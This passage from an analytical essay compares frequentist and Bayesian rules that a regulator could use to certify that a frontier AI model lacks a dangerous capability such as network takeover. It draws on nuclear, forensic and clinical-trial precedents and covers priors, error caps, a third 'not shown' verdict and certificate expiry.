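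The EU's general principle of equal treatment bars authorities from treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. American courts similarly expect an agency to explain why it treated similar cases differently. Two developers with different records are in different situations if earlier models predict a new model's success rate. In that case, a regulator that treated them alike would be ignoring evidence of danger. Otherwise, it has no good reason to treat them differently.

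Mayo raises a related objection to priors. She imagines a student who does very well in demanding exams but comes from a town where hardly anyone is ready for college. If an admissions officer uses the town's rate as the prior, the student may still seem unlikely to be ready, while a student with the same marks from another town gets in. Mayo thinks the marks are equally good evidence for both students. A Bayesian can answer that an officer who ignored the difference between the towns would admit more students who were not ready. Using the town's rate improves the officer's decisions on average, but it is unfair to a student from that town who is ready.

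Legal theorists face a similar puzzle about evidence that concerns only a group. In the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's version, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Anyone picked at random is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, yet few people think the organiser should win a lawsuit against a spectator on that basis. A new developer could raise the same objection if the regulator rejected its claim because other companies' recent models had the capability. The objection is weaker when the evidence comes from the developer's own previous model, which probably shares much of its data and training methods with the new one. It is also weaker if the developer only has to run more tests.

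Using a developer's record with earlier models seems fairest when it makes a claim of absence harder to establish. If the developer's last model took over the network in 10% of attempts, requiring 54 more attempts is a small burden that guards against a real danger. Cutting the requirement from 58 failed attempts to 20 because earlier models were weak is much riskier, since the developer was probably trying to make the new model stronger. Before giving credit for a good record, a regulator should have to show that such records have predicted the results of later models.

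## Can one rule combine the two?

A regulator can combine frequentist and Bayesian rules, but the field has no settled way of doing so. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines even for assessing confidence in AI safety cases.

Suppose two developers each report 60 failures and no successes. One is a newcomer with no earlier models, and the other is an established firm whose last model took over the network in about 10% of attempts. The regulator requires a 95% probability that the capability is absent under rules that use a posterior, and limits false certification to 5% under rules that use an error rate. The table uses invented settings to compare five rules.

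| Rule | Straight failures the newcomer needs | Straight failures the established firm needs | Verdict on 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way prior | 59 | 114 | Only the newcomer passes |
| Published prior | 74 | 74 | Neither passes |
| Likelihood-ratio reporting | 72 | 106 | Neither passes |
| Range of priors | 114 | 114 | Neither passes |
| Capped Bayesian rule | 59 | 59 | Both pass |

The rules disagree because 60 failures are barely enough for a 5% threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses 10% as an example threshold for an AI system that writes code to spread through a network and cause damage. At 10%, both developers would pass under all five rules. The paper also recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing the evaluation, before there are results to dispute.

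All five rules need a full record of the attempts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference require such records for published safety claims, including claims that a model is below a threshold. For a claim that a model refuses 99% of attempts to get around its safeguards, the required records would include the prompts, the scoring rubric and the exact model version. The paper notes that developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the rubric.

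### A prior that can only raise the requirement

Under the one-way prior, every developer needs at least 59 straight failures, and evidence from earlier models can only raise that number. The newcomer passes, but the established firm needs 114 straight failures because its record justifies the trend prior, Beta(4, 36).

The developer has to prove that the new model lacks the capability, but the regulator has to justify any increase by showing that the earlier model is a fair guide to the new one. The developer must disclose its results for every earlier model. Since those results can only hurt the developer, it would do better not to test its models on the task until it has to. The regulator could remove that advantage by requiring the test for every new model, or by running its own test on the earlier one.

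Requiring more failures in a row also makes harmless models less likely to pass. A successor with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 114 attempts only 32% of the time, compared with 55% for 60 attempts. If the firm planned 142 attempts and allowed at most one success, the successor's chance of passing would rise to 58%.

This rule was devised for this comparison and is not a published proposal for AI. The closest precedent is an index that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed to rate a reactor's backup systems, such as emergency generators. The index combines a plant's recent failures with a prior to estimate how much the risk of core damage has changed. In 2005, the NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* recommended adding a "backstop", under which a system with an improbably large number of failures loses its green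 rating whatever its index value. For about a third of the 100 systems in the pilot, it took fewer failures to reach the backstop than to change the index's colour. Plants therefore had to satisfy both a Bayesian estimate and a simple count, as developers would under the one-way prior.

### A prior that the regulator publishes

The regulator could instead publish one prior for each capability, based on all developers' results, and revise it on a schedule. Suppose this year's prior for network takeover is Beta(2, 18), which has a mean success rate of 10% and counts as much as 20 attempts. Sixty failures then give a 91% probability that the capability is absent, and both developers need 74 failures to reach the required probability.

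The regulator has to defend one prior in public for all companies, and each developer then has to reach 95%. Developers have less to choose, so they would probably try to influence the shared data. A company could withhold its strongest models' results or submit many weak models to bring down the average.

*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, also sets priors for the expected safety of a system's data, hardware and models before deployment, and updates them as the system operates. It isn't designed to certify that a particular capability is absent.

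The nuclear index shows how a shared prior can go out of date. Its failure rates were supposed to describe 1995 to 1997, but NRC staff found that they came from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when equipment failed two to four times as often. The old rates predicted about 177 failures in the pilot plants over three years, and the staff's replacement rates predicted about 84. The plants had 72. Using the old rates as a baseline would have made poor performance look normal.

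An old prior would favour AI developers too, because models keep getting more capable. If the regulator were still using last year's prior of Beta(1, 19), with an average of 5%, 60 failures would give a 98% probability of absence, and the developer would need only 40 to pass.

Copying the form of the nuclear priors would also be a mistake. They use the industry's average failure rate but typically give it the weight of only half a failure, so that a plant's own record counts for more. A prior worth half a success in five attempts has the same 10% average as Beta(2, 18), but with it, 60 failures would raise the probability of absence to 99%.

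### Developers report the evidence and the regulator supplies the odds

Forensic scientists often report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) says the institute has worked this way since 2010 and that a European network wants nearly sixty laboratories to do the same. The guideline, as quoted in NIST training material, tells experts to assess the value of their findings and not to give an opinion on the competing accounts.

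The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) takes a similar approach for England and Wales, although the Court of Appeal restricted likelihood ratios in *R v T*. Under its guidance, experts comparing two accounts should typically express their conclusion as a likelihood ratio, in numbers or words. The guidance also includes wording to explain that strong support for an account doesn't by itself make it more likely than not. It treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but "None of the material was present" may be an opinion. Likewise, a developer's report of 60 failures is a fact, but its claim that the capability is absent may be an opinion.

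The developer in the running example would report its likelihood ratio of 0.084, which compares a 5% success rate with a 1% rate. If the regulator sets the prior odds of presence at 1 to 1 for the newcomer, the probability of absence is 92%. If it sets them at 4 to 1 for the established firm, the probability is 75%. Sixty failures are enough only if the regulator starts with a probability of presence below about 38%. The burden of proof therefore depends on the prior odds the regulator chooses, and the regulator should publish them before testing starts.

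Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the exact counts, the likelihood ratio, and the loss ratio and prior odds used to set the required threshold. The template doesn't reserve the prior odds for the regulator, so that part of this rule was constructed from forensic practice.

For 60 independent attempts, the likelihood ratio gives the regulator no information beyond the counts, because the regulator can calculate it from them for any two success rates. The ratio is more useful when the developer has run a positive control. If the control shows that the set-up brings out only half of a model's ability, the regulator should compare measured rates of 2.5% and 0.5%. The likelihood ratio then rises to 0.30, and the newcomer's probability of absence falls to 77%. Kaur also wants developers to state how often their procedure would succeed against an acceptable model, or at least to give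 a cautious upper limit on that rate.

A developer could choose a favourable pair of success rates or a reference model whose abilities are unusually easy to elicit. The regulator can fix the rates in advance. The Forensic Science Regulator also recommends testing experts without their knowledge where possible. An AI regulator could similarly check the procedure by sending a developer a model whose abilities it already knows and seeing whether the developer finds them.

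Some forensic statisticians argue that a Bayesian can't simply multiply their own prior odds by someone else's likelihood ratio, because the ratio includes that person's judgements. Others reply that the person making the decision should always settle on their own ratio after hearing the expert. An AI regulator could do that by recalculating the developer's ratio from the logs.

### A range of priors

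*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) argues that there is no reason to pick a single prior when informed people disagree. It recommends a "community of priors" that runs from sceptical to enthusiastic. Before stopping a trial because a treatment seems to work, the organisers should check whether the results would convince a sceptic. If it seems not to work, they should check whether the results would convince an enthusiast. The paper also suggests that sceptical priors may suit regulators in particular.

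One example is a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer. Ten specialists interviewed beforehand would, on average, have recommended the therapy only if it raised one-year survival from 50% to 61.5%. Their opinions gave a fairly hopeful prior, while earlier trials gave a very pessimistic one. After 59 deaths, the probability that neutrons were good enough was 0.4% even under the hopeful prior, so the disagreement about priors no longer mattered. The monitoring committee endorsed the decision to stop recruiting patients.

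For a capability test, the sceptic is someone who expects the model to have the capability. Sixty failures are enough under the optimistic and uniform priors but not under the trend prior. The claim therefore fails whether the rule requires 95% under all three priors or only under the named sceptic's, which is the trend prior. Both developers need 114 failures to support the claim.

Choosing a sceptical prior is hard. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a standard recipe, equivalent to having already run about a quarter of the trial and found no difference between the treatments. For 60 attempts, the obvious version is 15 imaginary attempts at the tolerated 5% success rate, or three quarters of a success. But success rates can't go below zero, so a prior with a 5% average puts most of its probability below 5%. This supposedly sceptical prior gives a 64% probability of absence before testing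 and about 99% after 60 failures. A prior that gave full weight to an earlier model's 40 successes in 400 attempts would require more than 600 failures to support a claim of absence.

The developer has to convince the sceptic, and the regulator has to justify choosing that sceptic. The developer discloses its test record and any earlier results that the regulator used to set the range. Once the regulator publishes the priors, the developer has little left to manipulate, so lobbying would happen before then.

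### A Bayesian rule with capped error rates

Under the capped Bayesian rule, a developer uses a posterior but also simulates how often the rule would certify a capable model, and caps that rate. The FDA's draft guidance allows this approach for drugs. With a uniform prior, 58 failures in 58 attempts give a 95% posterior probability that the model's success rate is below 5%. But a model with a 5% success rate would pass this test 5.1% of the time, which is above a 5% cap, so the rule requires one more attempt.

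For the established firm, the result depends on how the regulator uses the cap. The table's figure of 59 applies if the developer may adjust the required posterior until false certification is just below 5%, which cancels the prior. If the regulator also requires a posterior of at least 95%, the firm needs 114 and the rule becomes the same as the one-way prior.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, writes that the exact effect of calibrating a Bayesian rule this way is unclear and may need more research. For 60 independent attempts, the effect is clear enough that the simulation isn't worth running. Simulation is more useful when the test involves several networks or early stopping, because a simple formula may give the wrong error rate in those cases.

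Under a combined rule, the developer has to show both a high enough posterior probability that the model lacks the capability and a low enough error rate, and disclose its prior, simulation scenarios and code. It could still leave out scenarios in which the rule performs badly. The regulator should at least require simulations with the success rate exactly at the threshold and with correlated attempts.

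The NRC also used simulations when it revised its index. It was concerned about false alarms as well as missed problems, because in 17 to 24% of the pilot systems, the plant could lose its green rating after just one more failure than expected. The staff proposed capping the contribution of the most serious failure at half the limit.

### A third verdict

Any of these rules could include a third verdict, "not shown either way". With 60 attempts, zero successes would show that the capability is absent, seven or more would show that it is present, and one to six would get the third verdict. The table gives the chance of each verdict.

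| True success rate | Capability absent | Not shown either way | Capability present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 60% | 39% |
| 20% | 0% | 3% | 97% |

A two-way verdict would put a model with one success in the same category as a model with 20. The third verdict separates them. It would also have suited Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

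Spiegelhalter and colleagues likewise call a trial "equivocal" when the results are compatible with either treatment being better. Under their approach, an AI regulator would declare a capability absent only if the results convinced the sceptic, and present only if they convinced the optimist. Sixty failures would meet neither condition. But under the optimistic prior, showing that the capability is present would take 13 successes in 60 attempts, which is far too many. The regulator would have to defend its optimistic prior as carefully as its sceptical one.

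The middle verdict must not impose lighter duties on developers than a finding of presence, or they would have a reason to test as little as possible. Developers who receive this verdict could also ask for more attempts, so the regulator would need a sequential rule to control the error rate. Alternatively, the regulator could let the developer make a weaker claim. After one success in 60 attempts, the developer could still claim a success rate below 7.7% at 95% confidence.

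The NRC has labelled mock attacks on nuclear plants "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency's staff recommended dropping all three labels, partly to end a win-or-lose mentality. Having a middle category evidently doesn't stop people from treating an exercise as a contest.

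### Expiry dates

A certificate should also expire, because better tools and elicitation methods can raise a model's success rate after the test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in other safety-critical industries, the safety case process continues throughout a system's life. The nuclear index uses only the latest three years of a plant's data, so older results drop out automatically.

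Under a Bayesian rule, the regulator can calculate the certificate's expiry date if it estimates how quickly elicitation improves. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a method that lifts the model above the threshold. The newcomer's 95.6% under the uniform prior would fall below 95% in about three weeks. With 120 failures, the certificate would last between five and six months. More failures could not extend it beyond about six months, because by then even someone who started out certain would be down to 95%.

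The 10% figure is invented. A frequentist regulator could set an expiry date, or require a new test when the developer changes the model, adds a tool or raises the computing budget. Developers might schedule their tests just before a better tool comes out, so requiring new tests after such changes would probably work better than expiry dates alone. Expiry has little effect once the developer has published the weights.

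### The case for one simple rule

Defenders of a single frequentist rule can point out that it is easy to check, treats every developer alike and doesn't depend on how closely a new model resembles an old one.

A deeper objection to assigning probabilities to the risks of advanced AI, raised in *Dark Speculation* (2025), is that people can't imagine all the relevant events. This is a serious problem for estimating total harm, but less serious for estimating the success rate on one named task, which must lie between zero and one. It becomes serious again when an analyst tries to assign a probability to elicitation methods that nobody has invented.

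Complicated rules can also be hard to maintain. A paper on the NRC's website argues for re-evaluating how the nuclear index updates its prior for very reliable valves. According to NRC meeting records from 2026, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, has recommended eliminating the index. But simple rules can have problems too. The NRC developed the index partly to replace "one-size-fits-all" limits that ignored how much each system mattered to a plant's safety.

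A simple rule still needs a tolerated rate that reflects the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that aviation has a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failures, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds and compare risks with different baselines. Without an agreed rate, developers could use the same formula and still be held to different standards.

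### The case for a fully Bayesian rule

Bayesians reply that a regulator is deciding about a particular model, so it needs the probability that this model has the capability. Ji cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that tying a Bayesian decision to long-run error rates creates confusion and gives decision-makers the wrong probability. On this view, the cap on false certification is a mistake, and the regulator should set the required posterior probability by weighing the losses from each kind of error.

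Spiegelhalter and colleagues compare a clinical trial to a medical test. A doctor can't interpret a positive result without knowing how common the disease is, and they think the same applies to evidence about a treatment. For AI, this reasoning suggests that as capable models become more common, evaluators should require more failures before concluding that a model lacks a capability.

A fully Bayesian rule could also account for weak elicitation, results from earlier models and expiry in one calculation. But under every combined rule except the capped one, unfavourable evidence from earlier models can already raise the requirement. The main addition is that favourable evidence could also lower it, which is riskier.

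*Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of Bayesian statistics for assessing health technologies, warns that subjective priors tend to be biased in predictable ways, and that nobody should take a prior seriously unless the evidence behind it is explicit. A regulator with logs from a dozen earlier models could meet that standard for network takeover, but for a task that no model has ever completed, it would have little more than a forecast to base its prior on.
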